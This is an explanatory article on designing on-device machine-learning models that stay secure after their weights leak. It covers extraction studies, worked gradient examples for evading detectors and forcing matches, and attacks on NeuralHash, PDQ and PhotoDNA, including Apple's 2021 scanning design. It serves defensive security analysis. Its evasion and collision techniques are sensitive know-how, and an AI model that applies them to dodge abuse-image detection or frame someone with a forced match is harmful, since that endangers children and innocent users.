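# Designing on-device models that stay useful after their weights leak

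## What an attacker gains from a leaked on-device model

An on-device model is a machine-learning model that is stored and runs on the user's own phone, computer or other hardware, without sending the input to a server. Phones use such models to recognise faces, read bank cards, transcribe speech and spot malware. Each model has an architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, and weights, which are numbers learned in training. Together these determine the output for any input, so anyone who has both can run the model anywhere.

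Running a model on the phone keeps the user's photos and voice there, lets the feature work offline and fast enough for live video, and reduces the developer's server costs, as Sun, Sun and colleagues point out in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of Android apps. In their sample, apps with on-device models (1,468) slightly outnumbered apps that called a model in the cloud (1,341). Some 872 apps carried a liveness detector, which checks that the camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph, while the cloud models they identified did nothing security-critical. On-device models have since taken on more tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, points to the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, which bring text generation and reasoning to phones.

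A hostile user gets the same model file as everybody else. A detector installed on ten million phones is also on the phones of the people whose malware or forged ID photos it is meant to catch.

### How easily shipped models come out

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and searched them for model files. Of the 1,468 apps that had on-device machine learning, 602 (41%) shipped their models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app could get the model. According to their conference slides, 26% of the machine-learning apps on Google Play encrypted their models, compared with 49% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant.

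Encryption offers limited protection because the phone has to decrypt the model before running it, which leaves a plain copy in memory. Sun and colleagues took 82 apps with apparently encrypted models, got the machine-learning feature running in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those. They report this as 66%, but 18 out of 29 is 62%. The rate can't be generalized to all apps, since the researchers chose most of the sample for popularity and variety. Many of the other 53 apps required a local phone number or bank account to start the feature, so the researchers couldn't test whether their models were safe. Because developers often buy models from the same few vendors, the 18 successful extractions exposed models used in 347 apps.

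These figures are old, but later work points the same way. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same memory technique on several apps and found that it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. It therefore worked on just over half, which is roughly the 2020 result. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) automated the next step, running the stolen model outside its app. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), reports that the tool managed this for 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%).

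Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) observe in *SoK*, a survey of model extraction, that ordinary encryption is very effective against bulk harvesting, and that copying models out of memory takes manual work and some luck for each app. That matters a lot to a company worried about piracy across a whole app store, but much less to the vendor of one abuse detector, whose opponent needs to succeed only once, on their own phone, with as much time as they like.

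Some developers go further and compile the model into machine code, so that no recognisable model file remains. In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) used language models to help recover models from such code. They rebuilt 88 compiled models almost exactly. They rebuilt another eight less faithfully because the compiler had rounded the weights to low precision, as is common on phones. These copies averaged 72% accuracy on their first guess.

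Developers can try to hide the weights in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the phone's software cannot read. Huang, Zhang and colleagues think only system-level protection of this kind could in theory stop theft from local storage. In practice, 54% of the machine-learning apps in the 2020 sample used the graphics processor for speed, and a trusted environment cannot easily reach it. Newer designs do better, but Huang, Zheng and colleagues still find no widely adopted version that ordinary developers can switch on. Scrambling the weights in software is less demanding but gives weaker protection. One scheme in their survey cut the share of weights an attacker could recover from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28.1% more memory. With any such scheme, the phone must still compute the original function whenever the user asks for it, so the pieces have to be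 put together somewhere on the device.

A vendor cannot recall a copied model and often will not know that it was copied. Vendors should therefore plan as if shipping a model to millions of users publishes it. Good hardware protection may delay a leak, and for some products that delay is worthwhile, but the design should not depend on the weights staying secret.

### What the weights are good for

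A white-box attacker has the model's weights and architecture and can compute its gradients. Here, the gradient measures how fast the model's score changes as each input number changes. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs.

Either attacker may want one of two things. Evasion means changing an input so that a detector fails to flag it. A forced match goes the other way: someone deliberately alters an innocent input so that the detector does flag it. (For a perceptual hash, a short code designed to survive resizing and light editing of an image, a forced match is a deliberate collision; Apple's NeuralHash is the best-known target.)

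A toy detector is enough to show why the weights help. Let it read four numbers between 0 and 1, say the brightness of four pixels, and flag the input whenever this score is above zero:

$$s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 0.5$$

The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the detector flags it. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, here (2, −1, 3, −2), so the attacker can lower the score by decreasing pixels with positive weights and increasing pixels with negative ones. Moving every pixel by ε in these directions lowers the score by ε × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 8ε, so the detector stops flagging the input once ε exceeds 0.05. With ε = 0.06, the input becomes (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.76) and passes with a score of −0.08.

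An attacker without the weights has to guess which way to push each pixel. There are 16 ways to push four pixels up or down by 0.06, and only one of them brings the score below zero. Guessing becomes less effective as the input grows. With *n* weights of equal magnitude *m*, an attacker who has the weights can move the score by *nm*ε. Random pushes mostly cancel, typically moving it by about √*n* × *m*ε, and are as likely to move it in the wrong direction as the right one. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 input numbers, so having the weights lets an attacker move the score nearly 400 times as far as a typical random guess. Because small changes add up across so many inputs, a change too small to see can fool an image model.

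Forcing a match uses the same calculation with the signs reversed. The harmless input (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) scores −0.2. Moving each pixel by 0.03 in the direction of its weight's sign, to (0.43, 0.47, 0.43, 0.57), raises the score to 0.04, so the detector flags it.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still do better than guessing if an attack built on another model transfers, meaning that it also works against the real one. Suppose the attacker has only a look-alike detector with weights (1, −2, 2, 1). Three of these four weights have the same sign as the real ones, so a change designed on the look-alike lowers the real score by (2 + 1 + 3 − 2)ε = 4ε. At ε = 0.06 the input still scores 0.16 and the detector still flags it. The attack needs an ε above 0.10, twice what it would need if designed with the real weights. How well an attack transfers depends on how closely the two models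 match in which input changes lower the score, and any design that varies the model between versions or devices relies on that match being poor.

Real networks are nonlinear, so their gradients change with the input. Attackers therefore take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

### Measuring the advantage

An attacker can usually convert a leaked mobile model into a format that supports gradients, even though the software that runs it on the phone computes only outputs. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's mobile format, which they extracted from 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022. Existing tools converted 16 of the models, while their own tool, REOM, converted 226 (92.6%). All 18 failures involved custom or outdated operations that REOM could not match to a standard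 equivalent. Conversion changed accuracy by at most 1.36 percentage points on the nine models for which they had test images.

The 92.6% figure is the share of models that were converted. To measure how often attacks fool a model, Zhou and colleagues attacked those nine models with and without the real weights. The attacker without the weights fine-tuned a similar public model and hoped that attacks built on it would also fool the target. Both attackers tried to change the label the target gave to images it had classified correctly. The table gives the success rate for five of the nine models under one of the study's two standard gradient attacks. "Size" is the length of the change to the image (the square root of the summed squared changes).

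| Model | Real weights, size 0.01 | Real weights, size 1.0 | Look-alike, size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 89.03% | 99.65% | 10.23% |
| Plants | 72.31% | 99.92% | 41.40% |
| Insects | 41.82% | 96.27% | 23.89% |
| Skin cancer | 1.91% | 100% | 3.02% |
| Plant disease | 0.80% | 100% | 1.96% |

The paper's headline result, in the first row, is that the attack succeeded 89.03% of the time with the weights and 10.23% without them, even though the white-box changes were a hundred times smaller. This is a fair measure of what the weights add for that model, but it is the most extreme of the nine results. At size 0.01, attacks had little effect on the skin-cancer and plant-disease models, with or without the weights. The comparison at equal size is more reliable. At size 1.0, the white-box attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on every model, while the look-alike attack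 succeeded 2% to 41% of the time. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, which is closer to what a forced match requires, the success rates were 72% to nearly 100% with the weights and never above 11% without them.

Hiding the weights of a model that an attacker can still run probably protects it less than the 10.23% in the table suggests. The attacker in that column worked through a look-alike model and never probed the target repeatedly, whereas someone with the app on their own phone can try input after input without any server noticing. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on Drebin, an Android malware detector, that succeeded 99.12% of the time after 77 queries on average.

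Huang, Zheng and colleagues raise a different objection, that copying a model does not give an attacker control over what other people feed into it. The owner of a phone decides what to photograph, so an attacker who wants that person's skin-cancer app to fail must find a way to influence the picture. This is right, and it makes many published attacks less alarming than they seem from their success rates. But the objection does not apply to a detector whose user is the adversary, because someone who sends malware or holds a forged face up to a loan app controls the input completely. Forced matches fall in between, because the attacker must get the altered file onto the victim's device, which is easy if the victim's app accepts pictures from strangers and harder otherwise.

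### What a defender can still hold back

Most published defences try to prevent the leak. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of on-device models, 44 of them about defences, and found no defence paper devoted to adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a model), although about a third of the attack papers covered such attacks. Their search included only work labelled as on-device, edge or mobile, so it left out a much larger general literature on robust models. Even so, the imbalance suggests that defences for phone models have mostly aimed to protect the model as property.

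Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher system should remain secure even after it falls into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle, as engineers now use it, is that security should not depend on a secret design, only on a key that the owner can keep and replace. Weights make a terrible key. Every user has them, and they stay the same until the next update. After a leak the defender has to look for something else to play the part of the key, and there are five candidates:

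- A model on the server. Users may see its verdicts but never receive its weights. If it closely resembles the local model, attacks will transfer to it anyway.
- Fresh randomness. The attacker can know exactly how the system adds noise or picks among models and still not know the draw that will decide a particular case.
- The next version of the model. Nobody can steal it before it exists, though an attack on the old version may carry over.
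- The versions on other devices. If phones carry different models, a copy from one of them reveals the others only in part, whereas with identical phones one working attack spreads to all of them.
- The power to act on a verdict. This is no secret at all, but the copy does not confer it. A local model that can only ask for a second look gives its attacker less than one that can lock an account.

Ordinary accuracy is the wrong measure of whether any of these keeps a leaked model useful, because it is calculated on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

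One test is how many bad inputs the system still catches when the attacker has the weights and has altered the inputs to evade detection. The result counts only under an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. A defence that stops an existing attack tool may work only against that tool.

Resistance to forced matches needs a separate test, because a detector can resist evasion better just by flagging more inputs. In the toy example, if the threshold is lowered from 0 to −0.1, the detector again catches the evasive input, which scored −0.08, but the gap between the threshold and the innocent input, which scored −0.2, is halved.

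The last test is how much harm follows when the local model flags something wrongly or misses something it should flag. That depends far more on the product than on the weights. If a mistaken flag only blurs a picture until the user taps it, the user loses a second. But if the flag sends a report to the police, an attacker can harm someone by sending them a picture made to force a match.

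## Attack studies: forced matches and evasion in NeuralHash and other image hashes

NeuralHash, a perceptual hash that Apple unveiled in 2021, is the best-known on-device detector whose flags could have led to a police report. Apple planned to run it on each iPhone to hash photos being uploaded to iCloud (Apple's online storage) and compare the results with hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism of its privacy and security. NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026). Researchers have attacked NeuralHash with access to its weights, and have attacked it and similar hashes without that access. Comparing the results gives some idea of how much a leak weakens such a detector.

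### How NeuralHash computes a hash

NeuralHash turns a picture into 96 bits in four steps, which Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, lay out:

1. The phone resizes the picture to 360 by 360 pixels and rescales the pixel values to lie between −1 and 1.
2. A small neural network of a type designed for phones converts the pixels into a descriptor, a list of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network so that a picture and its edited copies get nearly the same descriptor, while unrelated pictures get different ones.
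3. The phone multiplies the descriptor by a fixed matrix of random numbers with 96 rows. Each row defines a hyperplane, a flat boundary that cuts the 128-dimensional space of descriptors in two.
4. For each hyperplane, the phone records a 1 if the descriptor lies on the positive side and a 0 if it does not.

Two descriptors that are close together fall on the same side of most hyperplanes, so resizing or lightly compressing an image usually changes few or none of the bits in its hash.

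A three-bit version shows how someone with the weights can steer such a function. Take a picture of four pixels, with brightnesses *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the top row and *x*₃ and *x*₄ in the bottom row. Its descriptor has two numbers, one comparing top with bottom and the other comparing left with right:

$$a = x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$$

The three bits record whether *a*, *b* and *a* − 2*b* are above zero. The picture (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) has *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3 and *a* − 2*b* = −0.1, so its hash is 110. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 changes neither *a* nor *b*, so the hash stays the same, as intended.

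An attacker who knows the formulas can see that the third bit is the closest to flipping. Its value, *a* − 2*b*, equals −*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 3*x*₃ + *x*₄ in terms of the pixels. Moving each pixel by 0.02 in the direction of its coefficient's sign gives (0.78, 0.52, 0.38, 0.42), which raises the value to 0.06 and changes the hash to 111. This change is a fifth the size of the brightening, and it evades any system that requires an exact match.

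To force a match, an attacker must get all the bits right at once. Suppose the attacker wants the harmless picture (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose hash is 001, to match the hash 110 above. Raising *x*₁ and lowering *x*₄ increases both *a* and *b*. Changing each of these pixels by 0.06 gives the picture (0.46, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44), for which *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.02 and *a* − 2*b* = −0.02. All three bits have flipped, so the hash is now 110.

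Each of NeuralHash's 96 bits is an ordinary number until the last step, which keeps only whether that number is above or below zero. An attacker with the weights can compute how far each number is from zero and which pixels move it, then adjust the image in many small steps. An attacker who sees only the finished bits learns nothing from a change until one of them flips.

Forced matches are hard to prevent with perceptual hashing. With a cryptographic hash, the kind used to check that a file is intact, changing one pixel scrambles the whole output, so evasion is trivial and forced matches are practically impossible. A perceptual hash has to give similar pictures similar hashes. Educated Guesswork's 2021 blog post *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* points out that this lets an optimisation program move from one hash to another through small improvements. The post leaves open whether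 anyone could design a perceptual hash without this feature.

### The extraction and the first forced match

On 18 August 2021, news broke that someone using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar had found NeuralHash in Apple's current software, reverse-engineered it and converted it to a standard open format for neural networks. Apple had not yet started scanning anyone's photos. Another researcher, Cory Cornelius, used the converted model to produce two pictures that looked nothing alike but had the same hash. That same day, Dwyer (2021) suggested ways to limit the damage in *Mitigating the Collision of Apple's CSAM NeuralHash*. According to *neuralhash collisions* (2021), a second post by Dwyer for the computer-vision company Roboflow, by 19 August people were already making forced matches that looked much more natural.

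The first forced match came about a day after the weights became public. Educated Guesswork argued that this news changed little, because anyone who had followed Apple's proposal should have expected both forced matches and evasion. Evasion requires only the hash function and the picture to be altered. Framing someone with a forced match also requires knowing a hash on Apple's list. Apple kept the list secret, but anyone who had a listed picture could compute its hash with the extracted model.

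Ygvar noticed that different Apple devices give slightly different hashes for the same picture, because they round numbers differently and the errors build up over more than 200 layers. A forced match computed on a laptop might therefore be a few bits off on the victim's phone. An attacker can probably deal with this by pushing the value behind each bit a little further from zero. Educated Guesswork treated the discrepancy as Apple's problem, since by its account the system needed hashes to match exactly.

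Academic work with the extracted weights soon confirmed what the first examples suggested. Bhatia and Meng cite gradient attacks that used a little noise to evade NeuralHash or force matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe the changes used to force matches as imperceptible.

### Attacks that use only the hash's output

Even without the weights, a phone's owner can hash any picture and read the result. Bhatia and Meng blended pairs of unrelated photographs in different proportions and hashed the blends with NeuralHash. As the proportion changed, the share of hash bits that the blend had in common with each original rose or fell almost linearly. An attacker with only this access can therefore predict roughly how the hash will change. Ideally, an even blend would have a hash unrelated to that of either original.

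An attack using this regularity changed the hash in all 10,000 trials. The altered pictures averaged 0.981 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, though a few scored below 0.7. Forced matches were much harder. Attempts to match 150 target hashes got about six standard deviations closer than chance on average, but none produced an exact match.

Other hashes use fixed formulas and have no learned weights to steal. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021), Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye tested evasion on five of these, including PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019. Their attacker can compute as many hashes as they like and knows how different two hashes must be before the system stops treating them as a match. The attacker hashes many slightly different copies of a picture to approximate the gradient, which shows which changes move the hash fastest.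 The researchers attacked 10,000 pictures for each hash, at three matching thresholds. The attack failed on exactly one picture, for one of the hashes. The subject of each picture stayed recognisable, and PDQ seemed to need the most visible changes.

They also worked out how much better an attacker could do with full knowledge of the formula. PDQ and some of the others rely on the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. The core of such a hash is a matrix *A* whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. For any change δ to the picture, this gives

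$$\lVert A\delta \rVert \le \lVert \delta \rVert$$

so the output of this step can't move further than the picture itself does. To move it by a distance *T*, any attacker has to change the picture by at least *T*, whatever they know. In a test of this step on 1,000 small pictures, the attack that saw only outputs needed no more than twice this minimum 96% of the time. For those pictures, knowing the formula could at best have halved the size of the change.

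The obvious repairs did not look promising. A system can catch more altered copies by accepting looser matches, but then it flags more innocent pictures. For a list of 100,000 banned images and the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017, Jain and colleagues estimated at least a million false flags a day with the strictest thresholds they tried, and between 660 million and 3.3 billion with the loosest. Adding altered copies to the list would do little to catch other altered copies. When the researchers made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, the hashes of each picture's versions differed from one another by about the matching threshold.

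In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) took on the harder task of forcing matches using only a hash function's outputs. They attacked PDQ and PhotoDNA, a hash that Microsoft developed in 2009 and that many companies use on their servers to find abuse images. Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA, so the researchers used a leaked program as a black box. In each of 30 random pairs of ordinary photographs, they altered one picture until its hash was close enough to the other's to count as a match.

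The attack on PDQ succeeded for all 30 pairs in about three hours. For PhotoDNA, the paper reports 17 successes out of 30 in one passage and up to 27 in a comparison of attack versions, with runs of about four hours. The attacks left visible noise, especially for PDQ. The PDQ hashes could be made identical, but only by badly degrading the picture.

They also tested the kind of attack someone would have to use without access to the hash program. They trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then used gradients to attack the imitations. None of the resulting pictures fooled the real hashes. This is encouraging for anyone who keeps a hash on a server and never reveals its output, but the experiment covered only one kind of imitation, modelled on NeuralHash's network, and attacks on a closer imitation might transfer better. The result doesn't help protect a hash that runs on a phone,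 because the attacker already has the program.

### Why a later study found the hashes robust

In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They attacked PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash using 100 photographs and access only to the algorithms' outputs, and judged all three notably robust. They argued that earlier researchers had made the attacks look too easy by ignoring limits on the number of queries (hashes computed for each attack), limits on visible change to the picture, and how much the hash had to change.

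The table compares their results with those of the earlier studies. The query counts for the earlier studies are those Madden and colleagues give.

| Study | Attack | Queries per picture | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Evade PDQ | Up to 8 million | More than 27% to 35% of bits changed | 100% |
| Prokos and colleagues | Force a PDQ match | About 600,000 | At most 35% of bits differ from target | 100% |
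| Madden and colleagues | Evade PDQ | Up to 5,000 | At least 30% of bits changed | 1% |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade NeuralHash | Up to 5,000 | At least 30% of bits changed | 28% |
| Madden and colleagues | Evade PhotoDNA | Up to 5,000 | At least 30% of bits changed | 92% |
| Madden and colleagues | Force a match, any of the three | Up to 5,000 | Fewer than 10% of bits differ from target | 0% |

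The 92% for PhotoDNA is hard to reconcile with the word "robust". The two studies do disagree about PDQ, probably mostly because they allowed different numbers of queries. Madden and colleagues rejected any altered picture whose pixels had changed by more than 0.1 on average (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Jain and colleagues also reported how many pictures needed no more change than that. For PDQ at the loosest threshold, 73.4% did, against 1% in Madden and colleagues' later study. The two attacks used different algorithms, but Jain and colleagues' attack could also use up to 1,600 times as many queries, although most pictures needed far fewer than the maximum.

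A limit of 5,000 queries makes sense for a hash on a server, where the operator can see the requests and cut them off. The researchers also set the limit partly because their hash programs were slow and could not run in parallel. On a phone, the owner can leave the program running overnight, so the earlier results are a better guide to evasion for an on-device hash.

The cap on visible change matters more for forced matches. In the later study, forced PDQ matches changed each pixel by an average of 0.42, four times the cap, and PhotoDNA matches by 0.19. More queries alone would not have made those pictures count as successes. How much noise an attacker can add depends on the victim. A grainy picture may be good enough if the victim only has to keep it, but a human reviewer who sees it might well suspect tampering.

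The later study's definitions of success also favour the defender. It counted evasion as successful only if at least 30% of the hash's bits changed, and a forced match only if the hash came within 10% of the target. No actual system could impose both requirements, because it has a single matching threshold. If it accepts hashes that differ in up to 10% of their bits, an attacker can evade it by changing 11%. If it accepts differences of up to 30%, a forced match needs to get only that close to the target. This explains much of the gap between the two studies' evasion results for NeuralHash, where Bhatia and Meng counted a single changed bit as evasion and succeeded every time, while Madden and colleagues required at least 29 of the 96 bits to change.

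The later study also excluded attackers who have the weights, on the grounds that vendors keep their hashes proprietary and that Apple has replaced the version of NeuralHash whose weights leaked. That exclusion is reasonable for a hash kept on a server, but not for one shipped on phones.

The attacks made without access to the weights succeed at evasion and at forcing approximate matches, but none produced an exact forced match for NeuralHash. People with the weights produced one in about a day. If a vendor could keep the weights secret while the hash ran on the phone, that would make framing someone considerably harder but do little to stop users from evading the system.

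Madden and colleagues suggest flipping a tenth of the hash bits at random as a defence. This cut the best success rate against PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. But they tested it with the same attacks as before. An adaptive attacker could hash each picture many times and take the majority value of each bit. If the flipping happened on the phone, its owner might also be able to switch it off.

### Collisions that nobody made

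Two photographs can also match by accident. How often this should happen follows from a piece of arithmetic called the birthday bound, after the fact that in a group of only 23 people two probably share a birthday. The group is small, but it contains 253 pairs. In the same way, *N* pictures make about *N*²/2 pairs. If a hash has *b* bits that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each pair of unrelated pictures matches with probability 1/2^*b*, so the expected number of accidental matches is

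$$\frac{N^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{2^b} = \frac{N^2}{2^{b+1}}$$

This comes close to one when *N* is around 2^(*b*/2). For the 96 bits of NeuralHash that is 2^48, or about 280 trillion pictures.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on the 202,599 photographs in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and found the first natural collision after roughly 70,000 (about 2^16). The whole collection contained 12 collisions between clearly different pictures. With an ideal 96-bit hash, the chance of even one would have been about 1 in 4 × 10^18. They needed neither the weights nor any knowledge of how NeuralHash works.

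Part of the explanation is that some bits take the same value for most faces. If a bit equals 1 in a fraction *p* of pictures, two pictures agree on it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 for an even split but 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. In the face photographs, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that this alone would bring the first collision forward from 2^48 pictures to about 2^43.5. The rest of the drop is far larger and presumably comes from correlations between bits. Both effects are consistent with how NeuralHash works, since portraits look alike and their descriptors probably crowd into a small region that many of the random hyperplanes miss and others cut in much the same place.

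The collision rate among faces matched that expected from an ideal hash of about 31 bits. Heavily blurring the pictures reduced the effective length to 26 bits and raised the number of collisions to 270.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their paper as the first to demonstrate exact natural collisions in NeuralHash, but Dwyer at Roboflow had reported two in August 2021, the day after news of the extraction. Dwyer searched 1.43 million pictures from ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and found that a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a nematode worm. That is two matches in about a trillion distinct pairs (Dwyer's post says two trillion, which counts each pair twice), the rate expected from an ideal hash of about 39 bits. At this rate, a set of 200,000 general photographs would probably contain no collisions, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found none in their comparison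 set of pictures without people. Their new finding is how much worse the hash does on faces, which are common both on phones and in abuse images.

The birthday bound applies to matches between any two pictures in a set, whereas a scanning system compares each user's picture with a fixed list. With 31 effective bits (30.7 before rounding) and a list of 100,000 portraits like those in CelebA, an innocent portrait would match something on the list about once in 17,000 tries. This estimate is rough, because CelebA consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera and nobody has published the same test on actual abuse images. The researchers asked organisations that hold such images for help but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Apple's own test, as Roboflow reports it, produced three false matches among 100 million pictures, against a list of undisclosed size. Apple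 also planned to require multiple matches before anyone looked at an account, so a single false match would not have exposed a user.

PhotoDNA has a much longer hash of 1,152 bits, but it counts two hashes as a match if they are close enough. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tried two thresholds from the range that an earlier analysis had recommended as free of false matches. The stricter one gave one false match among the CelebA faces, and the looser one gave 32. They contrast this with a widely repeated claim that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion, which they trace to 2019 testimony by its co-creator Hany Farid. The size of the gap depends on whether one counts comparisons or images. The faces make up about 20 billion pairs, so the stricter threshold's rate is not far from one in 50 billion comparisons. But the requirement that Microsoft and Farid helped set in 2008 was one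 error in 50 billion images, each of which the system compares with an entire list. PhotoDNA falls far short of that requirement, at least on faces.

Both hashes also missed many pictures they should have matched. NeuralHash gave different hashes to about two thirds of the near-duplicates in CelebA, and PhotoDNA missed 24% at the stricter threshold and 18% at the looser one. These figures probably overstate the miss rates somewhat, because the researchers counted two separate shots of a person in almost the same pose as near-duplicates and, for NeuralHash, accepted only exact matches.

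The researchers notified Apple and Microsoft before publication. Apple told them it had reproduced all of their results, acknowledged the problems and said it was looking into solutions. Microsoft began discussions with the researchers, who confirm that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

Apple had already replaced the model around the end of 2023, when it shipped a new NeuralHash on Macs without explanation. The new model was trained at lower numerical precision, and according to the paper, nobody has yet reverse-engineered it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it as a black box on the same faces. It produced 12 collisions on the unblurred photographs, the same number as the old model, and more than 1,000 on the heavily blurred ones, compared with 270 for the old model.

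## Design analysis: Apple's secret second check on the server

In Apple's 2021 plan, a NeuralHash match only counted towards a threshold. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would check the matches with a different hash, and then a human would review them. Apple told reporters that it had never meant to keep NeuralHash secret, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*. The later steps therefore had to protect against forced matches.

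### From a photo to a report

Apple (2021) set out the whole sequence in a threat-model document, which examines how each part of the system might be abused:

1. The phone hashes each photo on its way to iCloud and compares the result with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. The encryption stops the phone from finding out whether the photo matched.
2. The phone encrypts the hash and a small copy of the photo in a "safety voucher", which it uploads with the photo.
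3. Now and then the phone sends a synthetic voucher instead. It contains only noise, but on Apple's side it looks like a match.
4. When an account has more real matches than the threshold, initially 30, Apple can open the vouchers of the matching photos.
5. Apple then has low-resolution copies of those photos and no others.
6. Apple's servers run a second, independent perceptual hash on the copies and compare the results with the known abuse images.
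7. If the second hash confirms the match, a human reviewer looks at the copies.
8. If they show abuse, the reviewer disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the police.

Step 1 uses private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists share without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) details the protocol, which uses points on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add these points together or multiply them by a whole number, but working out the multiplier from the result is meant to be infeasible.

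Write *h*(*x*) for the curve point made from a hash *x*, *G* for a fixed public point and α for a secret number that only Apple holds. The phone stores *L* = α*G* and, for each listed hash *x*, the point *P* = α*h*(*x*). To check a photo with hash *y*, it looks up the table entry where *y* would be, draws two random numbers β and γ, and computes

$$Q = \beta h(y) + \gamma G, \qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L$$

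The phone encrypts the voucher's outer layer with a key derived from *S* and sends *Q* with it. Apple multiplies *Q* by α. If *y* is the listed hash, the result is αβ*h*(*x*) + αγ*G*, which equals *S*, so Apple can derive the key. If not, *S* is effectively random and Apple can't decrypt the layer. The phone does the same computation in both cases, so its owner can't tell whether the hash matched.

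*A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) describes another locked layer inside each voucher. One key locks the inner layers of all of a user's vouchers, and each matching voucher gives Apple one share of that key, a method called threshold secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7 and two shares should be enough to recover it. The phone picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and uses points on it as shares, such as (1, 10) and (2, 13). A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line and therefore the key. To require 31 shares, the phone uses a curve that takes 31 points to determine.

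Synthetic vouchers obscure the number of matching photos in an account below the threshold. Without them, Apple could find that number by counting the vouchers whose outer layer opened. A synthetic voucher's outer layer also opens, but the voucher contributes nothing towards the inner key.

The word "private" caused some confusion about this design. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) referred to a "second private server-side algorithm", meaning Apple kept the algorithm secret. The protocol is private in another sense, because it hides non-matching photos from Apple. Apple could have published the second hash without exposing anybody's photos, or kept it secret while looking through every photo on its servers.

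### When Apple announced the second hash

The second hash became widely known on 18 August 2021, when Apple cited it in response to the first forced match. Schneier on Security's *More on Apple's iPhone Backdoor* (2021) doubted that it had been part of the design, because the original specification did not discuss it.

Apple's launch summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), doesn't mention a second check and goes straight from the threshold to manual review. The second hash is described in Apple's threat-model document, which MacRumors covered on 13 August in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document*. Its purpose is to reject innocent images that someone has altered to force NeuralHash matches. Apple had published this countermeasure five days before anyone produced a forced match. It is less clear whether engineers had planned it before the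 launch. The protocol paper, dated 29 July, says that "mechanisms outside of the cryptographic protocol" would detect attempts to inflate the number of matches, but it doesn't name any.

### What a threshold of 30 achieves

Apple measured an error rate of three in 100 million but assumed one in a million to be cautious. It called this margin two orders of magnitude, though it is a factor of about 33. It then chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

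Suppose an account holds *N* photos, each with a chance *p* of a false match, and the errors are independent. The expected number of false matches is λ = *Np*, and the chance of getting at least *k* is very nearly

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

For a million photos and an error rate of one in a million, λ is 1, which gives these results:

| Matches needed | Chance of a false flag |
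|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.37% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| 15 | 0.3 in a trillion |
| 30 | 1.4 in 10^33 |

Meeting Apple's target would take 15 matches, since 14 would just miss it at 4.5 in a trillion. At the error rate Apple measured, six would be enough.

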